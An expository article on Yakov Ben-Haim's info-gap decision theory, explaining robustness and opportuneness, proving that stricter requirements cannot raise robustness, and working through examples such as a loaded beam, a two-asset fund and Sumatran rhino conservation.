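# The robustness–performance trade-off in info-gap decision theory

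## How info-gap theory represents uncertainty and measures robustness

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when the choice depends on an estimate that may be badly wrong and nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the error. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, developed it from the mid-1980s onwards. Analysts rank options by robustness, meaning how wrong the estimate can be before an option fails a stated requirement. Making the requirement stricter usually reduces an option's robustness and, by the theory's central theorem, never increases it.

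An info-gap is the gap between what a decision maker knows and what she would need to know to decide reliably. Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, limits the term to ignorance that bears on a pending decision and its outcome. For example, an engineer choosing a bridge design may not know who will win the next election, but this is an info-gap only if the result affects the bridge.

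### From mechanical reliability to a general theory

The theory grew out of engineering problems. Ben-Haim describes the earliest, from 1985, in Technion's *Assay of Material*. An engineer wants to measure a small quantity of a radioactive element scattered through another material. A detector picks up the radiation, but the surrounding material absorbs part of it, so the signal depends on where the element lies as well as on its quantity. Choosing a probability distribution over the possible arrangements requires either a lot of data or strong assumptions about how the element got there. Ben-Haim wanted to place the detectors and interpret their readings without having to choose one.

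Mechanical engineers face the same difficulty with new materials and unfamiliar environments. They traditionally ask how probable it is that a machine will do its job. They can usually write down a probability distribution for the loads on it, but checking that distribution may be very hard. In Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*, Ben-Haim instead asks how wrong the models and data can be before the design fails to meet its performance requirements. A design that works over a wide range of error then ranks above one that works only if the engineer's knowledge is nearly right. His 1996 textbook, *Robust Reliability in the Mechanical Sciences*, built a theory of reliability on this question, and *Information Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2001) extended it to other fields, including project management, economics, medical decisions and environmental management.

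Info-gap theory builds on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for uncertainty that cannot. A life insurer with good mortality tables faces risk, while a manufacturer wondering whether a rival's unannounced invention will destroy demand for its product faces uncertainty. Later writers speak of deep or severe uncertainty when reliable probabilities are missing or the parties to a decision disagree about them.

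Ben-Haim acknowledges that info-gap theory is unnecessary when the models, including the probability models, are basically correct. The decision maker should then use them to get the best outcome she can. But if the models hide large errors, optimizing with them means relying on their flaws as much as on their merits. For such cases, Ben-Haim borrows the idea of satisficing from Herbert Simon, who introduced the word "satisfice" to economics and psychology. To satisfice is to pursue a course of action that meets the minimum requirements for a goal, instead of looking for the best possible result. Ben-Haim remarks that engineers have always done this, even when they say they are optimizing. They want a part that is light enough and strong enough for its specification.

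Satisficing alone often leaves several options, since more than one design may meet the specification on paper. Ben-Haim proposes robust satisficing, which means choosing the most robust of these options. This maximizes tolerance for error rather than the outcome.

### The info-gap model

Measuring tolerance for error requires a way to describe error without probabilities. Ben-Haim (2020) introduces one in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* using the example of a beam supported at each end. The designer has an estimate of the load at every point along the beam but does not know how much the true load may differ from it. For each number h ≥ 0, Ben-Haim therefore forms the set of all load profiles that stay within h of the estimate at every point, without requiring the designer to say which h is correct.

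In general terms, let u be the unknown quantity (a number, a list of numbers or a whole curve) and ũ the estimate of it. An info-gap model is a family of sets U(h), one for each h ≥ 0, that satisfies two axioms:

- Contraction: U(0) = {ũ}. At h = 0 only the estimate remains.
- Nesting: if h < h′, then U(h) ⊆ U(h′). A larger h gives a set at least as inclusive.

Ben-Haim calls h the horizon of uncertainty. The name depends on nesting, because without it a larger h would not mean more room for error. *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 1999) compares the sets to a balloon that swells and shrinks around the estimate. It also requires the sets to keep their shape when the estimate moves and to grow in proportion to h. Many engineering models satisfy these two additional axioms, but the definition of robustness does not use them, and Ben-Haim's later expositions treat only contraction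 and nesting as common to all info-gap models.

An info-gap model represents two levels of ignorance. The decision maker does not know where in U(h) the truth lies for a given h, and she also does not know how large h should be. An ordinary tolerance band, such as "the load is within 10 per cent of the estimate", involves only the first level, because it assumes a known limit on the error, whereas an info-gap model does not.

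The analyst uses what she knows to choose the estimate and the shape of the sets. If she suspects a hidden load on the left half of the beam, she lets the profiles deviate only there. For an earthquake, Ben-Haim takes the force of a typical shock over time as the estimate and limits the total squared deviation from it, so a real earthquake may differ greatly from the typical one for a moment but not for long. The calculated robustness depends on these judgements.

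### Why the horizon is not a probability

An info-gap model of u is consistent with infinitely many probability distributions and gives no reason to prefer one of them. It therefore differs from a uniform distribution, which treats all values of u as equally likely. Ben-Haim, in a list of answers from Technion (2015), calls it a common error to think that a uniform distribution expresses maximum ignorance. If a quantity lies somewhere between 0 and 100, for example, a uniform distribution implies a 10 per cent chance that it is below 10, which is a fairly definite opinion.

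Ben-Haim proved that, in most info-gap models, the size h of a set cannot by itself determine the set's probability, so h = 3 cannot mean, say, "90 per cent sure" wherever the set is centred. Suppose every set of size h had the same probability p. In most info-gap models one can find any number n of such sets that do not overlap. Their total probability, np, cannot exceed 1 however large n is, so p must be zero for every h. But if the sets also grow without limit as h increases, they end up covering everything, which has probability 1, so no probability function can satisfy both conditions.

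Ben-Haim's theorem excludes only a conversion from h to probability that would hold wherever the estimate lies. For one fixed estimate, any distribution assigns a probability to each U(h), and that probability never falls as h rises. But an analyst who has only an info-gap model cannot convert a horizon h into a probability, and the model gives her no reason to think that the truth is more likely to lie near the estimate than far from it.

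### Robustness

Two more ingredients complete the set-up. The reward R(q,u) is the outcome of option q if the unknown quantity turns out to be u, with larger values better. The requirement r is the least reward that the decision maker will accept. The robustness of option q is then

ĥ(q,r) = max { h ≥ 0 : min R(q,u) ≥ r, the minimum running over all u in U(h) }.

In words, the robustness of option q under requirement r is the largest horizon of uncertainty h for which the smallest reward, over all values of u within that horizon, is at least r. One can picture the calculation as a search that starts at h = 0, where the only possible value of u is the estimate, and checks that the option meets the requirement there. As h increases, the set of possible values grows, and each step of the search finds the value of u that is worst for this option. The search stops when the reward at that value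 just meets the requirement.

Because the sets are nested, a value of u that breaks the requirement stays in every larger set. An option that fails at one horizon therefore fails at every greater one, so the search has only one stopping point. If the option fails even at the estimate, no h passes the test, and *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) defines the robustness as zero. An option whose reward is high enough and does not depend on u has unlimited robustness.

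The beam makes a short worked case. Here smaller is better: the beam fails if the bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends it, exceeds a critical value M at any point. The analyst therefore looks for the largest moment within each horizon and requires it to stay at or below M. If the estimated load is the same all along the beam, w newtons per metre, and the beam has length L, then the worst profile at horizon h is the heaviest one, w + h everywhere. It produces its greatest moment at the middle, (w + h)L²/8. Setting this equal to M and solving for h gives Ben-Haim's result:

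ĥ = 8M/L² − w.

For example, suppose a beam 4 metres long can bear a moment of 3,000 newton-metres and the estimated load is 1,000 newtons per metre. Its robustness is 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 newtons per metre, which means the actual load can exceed the estimate by that much along the whole beam before the beam breaks. Robustness has the same units as the load, so an engineer can compare it with errors she has seen in practice.

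### A fund split between two assets

The running example is an investment problem from *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007), which simplified a portfolio problem of Ben-Haim's enough to work out by hand. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is a persistent critic of info-gap theory. He regards the theory as an instance of maximin, Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

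A fund divides its money between two assets. The estimated returns per unit invested are 16 for the first and 14 for the second, so ũ = (16, 14). The option q = (q₁, q₂) consists of the shares invested in each asset, which add up to 1, and the reward is the fund's return, R(q,u) = q₁u₁ + q₂u₂. Sniedovich used discs centered on the estimate as the uncertainty sets, so U(h) contains every pair of returns whose distance from (16, 14) is at most h.

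To find the robustness, write the true returns as u = ũ + v, where v is the error. At horizon h, the error can be any vector of length at most h. The return splits into two parts,

R(q,u) = (q₁ũ₁ + q₂ũ₂) + (q₁v₁ + q₂v₂).

The first bracket is the predicted return. The second is the effect of the error, and it does the most damage when v has its full length h and points in exactly the opposite direction to q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its value is then −h|q|, where |q| = √(q₁² + q₂²) is the length of the vector q. So the worst return within horizon h is the predicted return minus h|q|. It falls in a straight line as h grows, and it reaches r when

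ĥ(q,r) = (predicted return − r) / |q|.

If the predicted return is below r, the formula gives a negative number and the robustness is zero.

A fund with 60 per cent in the first asset and 40 per cent in the second has a predicted return of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 14 = 15.2. The length of q is √(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.7211. For a requirement of r = 10, the robustness is (15.2 − 10)/0.7211 = 7.21.

In the worst case at that horizon, both assets return 10 and the fund earns exactly 10. The point (10, 10) lies 7.21 away from the estimate of (16, 14), and any error shorter than that, in any direction, leaves the fund above its requirement. Many larger errors do too. If the first asset returned 30 and the second only 5, the estimate would be off by more than 16, but the fund would earn 20. Robustness measures the size of error that the fund can withstand in the least favourable direction.

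The circles simplify Ben-Haim's original problem, which allows any number of assets and uses ellipsoids. The analyst shapes these according to how much the returns have varied in the past and how far they have moved together. A circle treats the two assets as equally uncertain and their errors as unrelated. If the second asset had varied only half as much as the first, an ellipse half as wide in that direction would be the better choice, and the same 60/40 fund with the same requirement would have a robustness of 5.2/√(0.36 + 0.04) = 8.22. This is higher than the 7.21 found with circles because the set at each h is smaller, not because the fund is safer. Comparing the robustness of two funds therefore makes sense only if the analyst has fixed what a unit of h means for both.

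## Why a stricter requirement cannot be more robust

The 60/40 fund has a robustness of 7.21 when its managers require a return of 10. Suppose they now require 12, without changing the investments, the estimate or the uncertainty sets. The robustness may fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. In general, for any fixed option q,

if r′ > r, then ĥ(q,r′) ≤ ĥ(q,r).

Ben-Haim mentions in his lecture notes that this result is nicknamed the pessimist's theorem. A pessimist expects high aspirations to be more vulnerable to surprise than modest ones, and Ben-Haim presents the trade-off as a way to quantify that intuition.

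### The proof

Let m(h) be the worst reward that option q can give within horizon h, which is the minimum of R(q,u) over all u in U(h). A horizon passes requirement r if m(h) ≥ r, and the robustness is the largest horizon that passes.

1. Take any horizon h that passes the stricter requirement, so that m(h) ≥ r′.
2. Because r′ is greater than r, m(h) is also at least r, and h passes the laxer requirement too.
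3. The horizons that pass r′ therefore form a subset of those that pass r.
4. The largest member of a subset cannot exceed the largest member of the whole set, so ĥ(q,r′) ≤ ĥ(q,r).

If no horizon passes r′, the robustness at r′ is zero by definition, and robustness never goes below zero.

None of these steps uses nesting, so the inequality would hold even if the sets were not nested. Nesting ensures that U(h) loses no members as h grows, so the curve of worst reward against h can only fall or stay level. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Modeling and Design of a Hertzian Contact*, points out that the robustness curve is then this worst-case curve with its axes exchanged. One finds the requirement on the reward axis and reads off the horizon at which the worst reward has dropped to that level.

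For the 60/40 fund, the worst return within horizon h is 15.2 − 0.7211h. Setting this equal to the required return and solving for h gives a robustness of 7.21 for a requirement of 10, 4.44 for 12, 1.66 for 14 and 0 for 15.2.

### The cost of robustness

The managers gain 1/0.7211, or about 1.39, units of robustness for each unit of required return they give up. Ben-Haim calls this exchange rate the cost of robustness. The steeper the robustness curve, the lower the cost, because the same reduction in required return adds more tolerance for error.

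The fund's curve is a straight line, so robustness trades against performance at a constant rate, but the rate varies in Ben-Haim's study of two spheres in contact. A force of 1,000 newtons presses a steel sphere against a bronze one, and the designer needs them to compress by at least some critical amount. The metal may be stiffer than she estimates, which would reduce the compression. Her estimate predicts 22.6 microns. By Ben-Haim's formula, a requirement of 20 microns tolerates a stiffness up to 20 per cent above the estimate, and a requirement of 18 microns tolerates up to 41 per cent. Lowering the requirement by the first 2.6 microns therefore adds 20 percentage points of tolerance, and lowering it by the next 2 microns adds 21. The theorem alone does not show that each micron adds more robustness as she relaxes the requirement.

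### Zeroing

The fund has no robustness at a required return of 15.2 because that is its predicted return. It meets the requirement if the estimate is exactly right, but an arbitrarily small error in the wrong direction leaves it short. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing.

In *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, Ben-Haim (2024) considers a beam clamped at one end, as a simple model of a crane or an aircraft wing. The designer wants to limit how far it swings under a load that she can only estimate. One design may have a smaller predicted swing than another, but Ben-Haim argues that this is "not a good basis" for preferring it, because the design has zero robustness for keeping the swing as small as predicted.

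In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) applies the same reasoning to model fitting. In his terms, an economist who chooses the model that fits past data most closely has zero immunity to errors in the model's structure. He recommends accepting a slightly worse fit in exchange for some robustness.

Zeroing alone does not support the conclusion about choice. Zero robustness does not mean that the fund will probably miss its prediction, since the 60/40 fund earns 15.2 or more in half of every disc around the estimate. Zeroing also does not favour one option over another, because each has zero robustness at its own predicted outcome. Ranking options by their predictions goes wrong only if their worst outcomes deteriorate at different rates. If two funds have the same slope, the one with the higher predicted return is also more robust at any requirement below that return. Ben-Haim's case against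 relying on predictions therefore also needs the cost of robustness. He worries that a less promising design may overtake one with an excellent prediction and a high cost of robustness once the designer asks for some tolerance of error.

### When the decrease is not strict

The theorem allows robustness to stay the same when the requirement becomes stricter. This always happens above the predicted outcome. For example, the 60/40 fund has zero robustness at both 16 and 17. Below the predicted outcome, a stricter requirement always has less robustness if the worst reward falls continuously and strictly as h grows. Zeroing also holds under these conditions, but info-gap models do not guarantee either one. Ben-Haim notes in *Info-Gap Economics* that the worst reward need not be continuous, and he adds continuity and strictness as separate assumptions where his proofs need them.

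A made-up contract illustrates what can go wrong. A builder's reward is 20 minus the whole-number part of the error in her schedule, measured in days, so she loses 1 for each complete day of error and nothing for a few hours. The worst reward is 20 at every horizon below one day and drops to 19 when h reaches 1. A requirement of 19.5 then has a robustness of 1, and so does a requirement of 20. (The horizon h = 1 itself fails, but Ben-Haim's lecture notes define robustness as the least upper bound of the horizons that pass.)

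Strictness fails here because the sudden drop from 20 to 19 makes every requirement above 19 and up to 20 equally robust. Zeroing fails because the level stretch before the drop gives the builder a full day of tolerance even when she requires exactly her predicted reward. The theorem still holds, since the lower requirement of 19 has a robustness of 2.

Level stretches also occur in published analyses. Ben-Haim and Cogan, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, study a system that fails if it is too stiff. The designer can only estimate the probability distribution of the stiffness, and she requires the probability of failure to stay below a limit. The estimated probability of failure is 0.00135, and the analysts' restrictions on the distribution prevent the true probability from exceeding twice that. Robustness rises from 0 at a limit of 0.00135 to 1 at 0.0027, then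 jumps to infinity. Limits of 0.003 and 0.004 are equally robust, because no distribution in the model violates either.

### Comparing different options

The theorem concerns movement along a single option's curve. Another option's curve may lie above it throughout, so a better option need not be more fragile. Ben-Haim's wording sometimes invites the opposite reading, as in "higher quality is achieved only by accepting lower robustness".

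A fund with 40 per cent in the first asset and 60 per cent in the second has a predicted return of 14.8. Its vector of shares has the same length as that of the 60/40 fund, so the two curves have the same slope.

| Required return | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of the 60/40 fund | 7.21 | 4.44 | 1.66 | 0 |
| Robustness of the 40/60 fund | 6.66 | 3.88 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Robustness of the best mix for that requirement | 7.21 | 4.47 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

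The 60/40 fund has the higher predicted return and is more robust at every requirement that either fund can be expected to meet, so managers can switch to it from the 40/60 fund without giving up either. Its robustness is 6.80 at a requirement of 10.3, while the 40/60 fund's is 6.66 at the less strict requirement of 10.

Extra resources can have the same effect. In a problem from Ben-Haim's lecture notes, a town releases waste into a river and measures the density of biomass at evenly spaced sites downstream. If no site sets off the alarm, the town wants to be sure that the total biomass is below a critical amount, but it is uncertain how steeply the density can rise and fall between sites. Going from five sites to nine halves the gaps. This lowers the largest total that the estimated steepness allows and doubles the robustness gained for each unit increase in the critical amount. Nine sites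 are therefore more robust than five at every requirement that five can meet if the estimate is correct, although the town has to pay for four more instruments.

A decision maker who can switch freely between options still faces a trade-off. By the theorem, the most robust option for the stricter requirement r′ is at least as robust for the laxer requirement r, and the most robust option for r must do at least as well. The best attainable robustness therefore cannot rise with the requirement either. The last row of the table gives this best robustness for the two assets when the managers cannot borrow. The best mix holds 60 per cent in the first asset at a requirement of 10, two thirds at 12, and 100 per cent from 14 upwards. Changing the mix reduces the loss of robustness but does not eliminate it.

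Ben-Haim worked out the best attainable robustness in general for assets with equal predicted returns. If the uncertainty sets are circles and both predicted returns are 15, the most robust fund is an even split between the two assets, whatever the required return r. Its robustness is √2 × (15 − r), which falls linearly as r rises.

### Is the theorem trivial?

Because the proof is so short, one can reasonably object that the theorem merely restates the definition of robustness. It is like observing that raising an exam's pass mark cannot increase the number of candidates who pass. The objection seems mathematically right. The inequality holds however bad the model or the estimate is, so it gives no information about the bridge, fund or river being modelled.

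The calculation is useful because it shows how much robustness a stricter requirement gives up. The fund's managers know without calculating that a return of 12 is harder to secure than a return of 10, but they probably do not know that requiring the extra 2 units reduces the error they can tolerate from 7.21 to 4.44. They decide whether the higher return is worth that reduction. Ben-Haim compares the choice to gambling because it depends on how much security someone will exchange for reward, although the calculation uses no probabilities.

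Unlike the theorem, the exchange rate depends on the shape of the sets. If the sets were ellipses half as wide in the direction of the second asset, instead of circles, each unit of return given up would add 1.58 units of robustness rather than 1.39. Ben-Haim (2003), in *Info-Gap Decision Theory For Design And Planning*, calls the trade-off between performance and immunity to uncertainty "irrevocable". This is accurate for the direction of the trade-off, with the exceptions above, but its size can change whenever the analyst revises the model.

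### Opportuneness

An error in the estimate can also be good news. Ben-Haim therefore defines a second measure, opportuneness, for a windfall reward w that is better than the predicted outcome:

β̂(q,w) = min { h ≥ 0 : max R(q,u) ≥ w, the maximum running over all u in U(h) }.

This is the smallest horizon at which a reward of w becomes possible, though not guaranteed. A small value is desirable because a slight error in the estimate is then enough to make the windfall possible. The best return of the 60/40 fund within horizon h is 15.2 + 0.7211h, so a windfall of 20 becomes possible at h = 6.66 and a windfall of 22 at h = 9.43.

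Opportuneness has a similar trade-off, with nearly the same proof. Any horizon of uncertainty that makes a return of 22 possible also makes a return of 20 possible, so a higher windfall target can never require less uncertainty. Like robustness, opportuneness is zero at the predicted return of 15.2, because that return is possible with no error.

Protection against bad surprises sometimes, but not always, comes at the expense of good ones. In the earlier example of two assets with a predicted return of 15 each, a requirement of 10 and a windfall of 20, an even split has a robustness of 7.07, and the windfall becomes possible at an uncertainty of 7.07. Putting everything into one asset lowers both numbers to 5. Diversifying therefore protects the fund better, but the windfall becomes possible only at a greater level of uncertainty. Ben-Haim calls the two measures antagonistic when a change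 of option improves one and worsens the other, and sympathetic when both improve together.

The 60/40 and 40/60 funds are a sympathetic case. For the same requirement and windfall, the 60/40 fund has a robustness of 7.21 and an opportuneness of 6.66. The 40/60 fund has a robustness of 6.66 and an opportuneness of 7.21, which is worse on both counts because a lower opportuneness value is better. Diversifying between equally promising assets narrows the range of returns around an unchanged prediction, whereas moving from 40/60 to 60/40 shifts the whole range upwards. In *Info-Gap Economics* Ben-Haim gives a condition that covers such shifts: in any given set, the option with the higher minimum reward must also have the higher maximum reward. Under this condition and some further assumptions about continuity, a consumer who chooses for robustness and one who chooses for windfalls buy the same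 goods if their budgets and targets match.

Many problems contain both patterns. For the vibrating beam, Ben-Haim sketches how the two measures typically change as the designer varies one feature, such as the stiffness. Robustness is greatest at one value of that feature and opportuneness is best at another. Between the two values, any change improves one measure and worsens the other. Outside them, the designer can improve both at once. The conflict would disappear completely only if the two values coincided, which he does not expect to happen often.

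Ben-Haim (2024) has since proved, in *Evidence and uncertainty*, that the conflict is unavoidable for a special kind of opportuneness. He observes that a surprisingly poor result can be valuable because it exposes a flaw in the model. An engineer might deliberately apply a very large load in a test for this reason. Ben-Haim therefore measures this opportuneness by the smallest horizon at which the reward could fall as low as some informative value. This number and the robustness come from the same worst-case curve, so they are equal at any given level of reward. Whatever raises the robustness also raises the amount of error needed for an informative failure. He adds that robustness and the usual kind of opportuneness may still improve together.

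Ben-Haim (2026), in *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness*, studies intelligence analysts who must decide how much to assert, for example about whether and when China will invade Taiwan. A more informative assertion is usually less reliable. Here an assertion is opportune if a little more evidence could make it much more informative. Under the conditions he identifies, robustness and opportuneness both worsen as the assertion becomes more informative.

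When the two measures do rank options differently, Ben-Haim expects most decision makers to go by robustness and to use opportuneness for fine-tuning.

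## Choosing between options by their robustness

The fund's managers could put all their money in the first asset. The predicted return is then 16, against 15.2 for the 60/40 split, so a manager who trusts the estimates would do it. A manager who follows robust satisficing goes through three steps instead:

1. Choose a requirement, and discard any option that would fail it even if the estimate were right.
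2. Calculate the robustness of each remaining option and pick the highest.
3. Repeat this for other requirements, to see whether and where the choice changes.

For the single asset, the vector of shares has length 1, so its robustness is simply 16 − r.

| Required return | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of the single asset | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Robustness of the 60/40 fund | 7.21 | 4.44 | 3.05 | 1.66 | 0.28 |

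The two curves cross where 16 − r = (15.2 − r)/0.7211, which is at a required return of about 13.1. Managers who need less than that should split the money, and managers who need more should put it all in the first asset. Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal. It happens because the first asset's return is 0.8 higher at h = 0, but its cost of robustness is also higher, since its worst return falls by 1 for each unit of h while the split fund's falls by 0.72.

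The reversal is abrupt only because the managers have just two options. If they can choose any split, then for a requirement r below 14 the most robust one divides the money between the first and second assets in the ratio (16 − r) to (14 − r), so the first asset's share rises smoothly with the requirement. At the crossing point, a fund with 77 per cent in the first asset has a robustness of 3.00, compared with 2.87 for both original options. A third option may therefore be worth looking for when two curves cross near the requirement.

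### Innovation dilemmas

Engineers often have to choose between a new design with a better predicted outcome and a familiar one whose behaviour they understand better. Ben-Haim calls this an innovation dilemma. More can go wrong with the new design, so its robustness grows more slowly as the engineer relaxes the performance requirement, and the familiar design may become the more robust of the two.

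Ben-Haim illustrates this with a hole drilled in a large plate under tension, an example based on a master's thesis by Or'el Sha'eir. Stress concentrates at the edge of the hole, and more so if the edge is irregular. The stress concentration factor is the ratio of the stress at the edge to the stress far from the hole, so a lower factor is better. The designer can leave the hole as drilled or polish it. The unpolished hole should be circular, but drilling may leave fine blemishes that greatly raise the stress. Polishing removes the blemishes but is slightly eccentric, which distorts the circle.

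The predicted factor is 2.0 for the unpolished hole and 2.9 for the polished one. Ben-Haim models the uncertain edge as a circle plus a sum of ripples, with up to 100 ripples for the unpolished hole and up to 20 for the polished one. The unpolished hole's ripples can also be larger at any given horizon of uncertainty. The robustness curves cross at a factor of about 3.3, so a designer should polish the hole only if she can accept a higher factor than that. If her limit is 3.1, for instance, both predicted factors are acceptable, but the unpolished hole is more robust.

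Neither hole is much of an innovation, but the curves cross in the way Ben-Haim describes. He says the crossing resolves the dilemma, which seems right for a designer who already knows what factor she can accept. Anyone else still has the difficulty of choosing that requirement.

### The Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s, only a few small populations of the Sumatran rhino survived. In 1987, Lynn Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it, and captive breeding came out best. In practice, captive breeding failed to increase the rhino's numbers, and capturing wild animals substantially harmed at least some populations. *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed a simplified version of the problem with info-gap theory.

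They considered three options and four possible causes of decline, and assumed that the decline had only one cause. The utility of an option is the probability that the population survives for 30 years. They chose the numbers subjectively, for illustration.

| | Poaching | Habitat loss | Demographic accidents | Disease | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this cause | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
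| Utility of captive breeding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.195 |
| Utility of a new reserve | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Utility of translocation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Captive breeding has the highest expected utility, largely because it protects the animals from poachers. But it does almost nothing against demographic accidents (bad luck in births and deaths within a small population), which are the most probable threat. Regan and colleagues let every probability and utility in the table differ from its estimate by up to a fraction h, with the probabilities still adding up to 1. They require expected utility to reach a set minimum.

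For a requirement of 0.12 they recommend captive breeding, though they warn that its robustness is rather low. For 0.07 they recommend the new reserve, with a robustness of about 0.34. No option meets a requirement of 0.2 or more, so a manager who wants that much has to accept less or find another option. They estimate that the reserve overtakes captive breeding at a horizon of about 0.15.

These horizons do not follow from the published table and formulas. In the worst case at horizon h, all the utilities fall by the fraction h, demographic accidents become more probable by the same fraction, and the other threats become less probable. The lowest expected utility is then (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h) for captive breeding and (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h) for the reserve. Both are about 0.071 at a horizon of about 0.41. The recommendations still hold, but if the required expected utility is 0.07, the reserve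 is only slightly more robust than captive breeding (0.413 against 0.411). If it is 0.12, captive breeding has a robustness of 0.22 and the reserve 0.11.

On these numbers, captive breeding is the most robust option for every requirement between 0.071 and 0.195. The reserve becomes the most robust option only if a manager will settle for a 7 per cent chance of the population surviving 30 years. The study illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that the method would have prevented the mistake. Regan and colleagues list other possible reasons for the failure, including threats that the decision tree left out, threats that acted together, and bad luck.

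### A comparison with Robust Decision Making

Info-gap theory is one of several methods for finding robust options without agreed probabilities. Another is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed. Its users test each option against many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. An info-gap analyst, by contrast, starts from the estimate and considers larger and larger departures from it.

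Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both methods to the same climate policy problem. The details here come from Sniedovich's (2011) hostile review of their 2011 preprint, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. The researchers compared four strategies for greenhouse gas emissions across 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities. They used a version of DICE, an economic model of climate change, modified so that a major system of Atlantic currents can collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passes an uncertain threshold.

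The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they handle imprecise information about probabilities. The similar results give some reassurance that recommendations do not depend entirely on the method, but one problem with four strategies cannot show much more than that. Sniedovich could not check the results because the preprint did not specify the reward function. He also questions searching outwards from an estimate when a computer could easily evaluate all four strategies in all 2,662 futures.

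Sniedovich also objects to the preprint's claim that both methods summarize trade-offs and that neither strictly ranks the options. He calls this a distortion because Ben-Haim's writings plainly tell the decision maker to choose the most robust option. He is right for any fixed requirement. But if the curves cross, the ranking changes with the requirement. For the fund's managers, the most robust option at a requirement of 12 is different from the one at 14. The theory does not combine these rankings into a single order.

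### Is the more robust option likelier to succeed?

A robustness of 7.21 is not a probability, but a manager might hope that a more robust fund is more likely to meet its requirement. Ben-Haim calls robustness a "proxy" for the probability of success when the two always rank options in the same order. The manager could then choose the option most likely to succeed without knowing its probability of success. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness to be a proxy, and *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) sets out the proofs with many examples.

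The easiest case resembles one of his examples, a trip to the airport. A traveller does not know how long the journey will take. If she allows 90 minutes, she can tolerate a longer delay than if she allows 60. She is also at least as likely to catch her plane, whatever the probabilities are, because any journey short enough for the 60-minute plan is short enough for the 90-minute one. The argument works because the journey time is the only unknown, a longer journey never helps her, and her choice of plan affects neither the traffic nor her uncertainty about it.

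Often the choice does affect the uncertainty. For example, the mix of assets in a fund affects how much its return varies. For such cases Ben-Haim requires "coherence" between the uncertainty sets and the true probability distribution. He describes this as a weak overlap of information, but the first part of the formal definition is that one option has the higher probability of success. The second part compares how far each option's worst case lies from the point of failure, and by Ben-Haim's lemmas it holds exactly when the same option is also the more robust. The general theorem's conditions therefore come close to assuming its conclusion, that the rankings by robustness and by probability of success agree. An analyst who does not know the probabilities needs one of the special cases, whose conditions she might be able to check.

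One of these covers the fund. The theorems require a single unknown number, but the managers care about the two asset returns only through the fund's total return, so that can serve as the unknown. Suppose the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same standard deviation σ. The total return is then also normally distributed. Its mean is the predicted return and its standard deviation is σ|q|, so the probability of earning at least r is

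Φ((predicted return − r) / (σ|q|)) = Φ(ĥ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since σ is the same for every mix, the probability depends on the mix only through ĥ and rises with it. If σ is 4, the 60/40 fund has a 96 per cent chance of earning at least 10, and the single asset has a 93 per cent chance. For a requirement of 14 the order reverses, with 66 per cent for the split and 69 per cent for the single asset. The managers do not need to know σ to know which fund is likelier to succeed. They do not even need the normal distribution, because the same argument works for any distribution with circular symmetry around the estimate.

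Ranking options by robustness stops working if the circles have the wrong shape. At a requirement of 13.5, the single asset has a robustness of 2.5 and the 60/40 fund 2.36. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 4 for the first asset and 2 for the second. The fund, though less robust, then has a 75 per cent chance of meeting the requirement, compared with 73 per cent for the single asset. Ellipses half as wide in the direction of the second asset would have ranked the fund first.

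This is because robustness measures only the distance to the nearest failure. The single asset meets a requirement of 13.5 whenever the first asset earns at least that much. Only the split meets it if the first asset earns 12 and the second 20, and only the single asset does if they earn 14 and 5. Each option therefore succeeds in some cases where the other fails, and the distance to the nearest failure does not determine how probable those cases are. Ben-Haim makes the same point in general terms and accepts that his conditions may not hold in practice.

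It is unclear how often they hold. Ben-Haim writes that robustness is a proxy for probability in a "very wide range of economic decisions", but he cites work by Lior Davidovitch showing that such theorems need very strict conditions. In an abstract reproduced in Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, he says only that robust decisions are "sometimes good probabilistic bets". The result for the fund relies on errors being centred on the estimate and on knowing which asset is more uncertain, and by how much. Managers facing deep uncertainty may not know whether the errors are centred or how the assets' uncertainties compare.

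Ben-Haim answers that people and animals can learn suitable uncertainty sets by trial and error, even without being aware of it. Those whose sets match the real distribution well enough will succeed more often and so tend to survive. This is plausible for an animal that has to find food every day, but it doesn't help much with a decision that someone makes only once, such as where to put the last rhinos.

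### What the theory leaves to judgement

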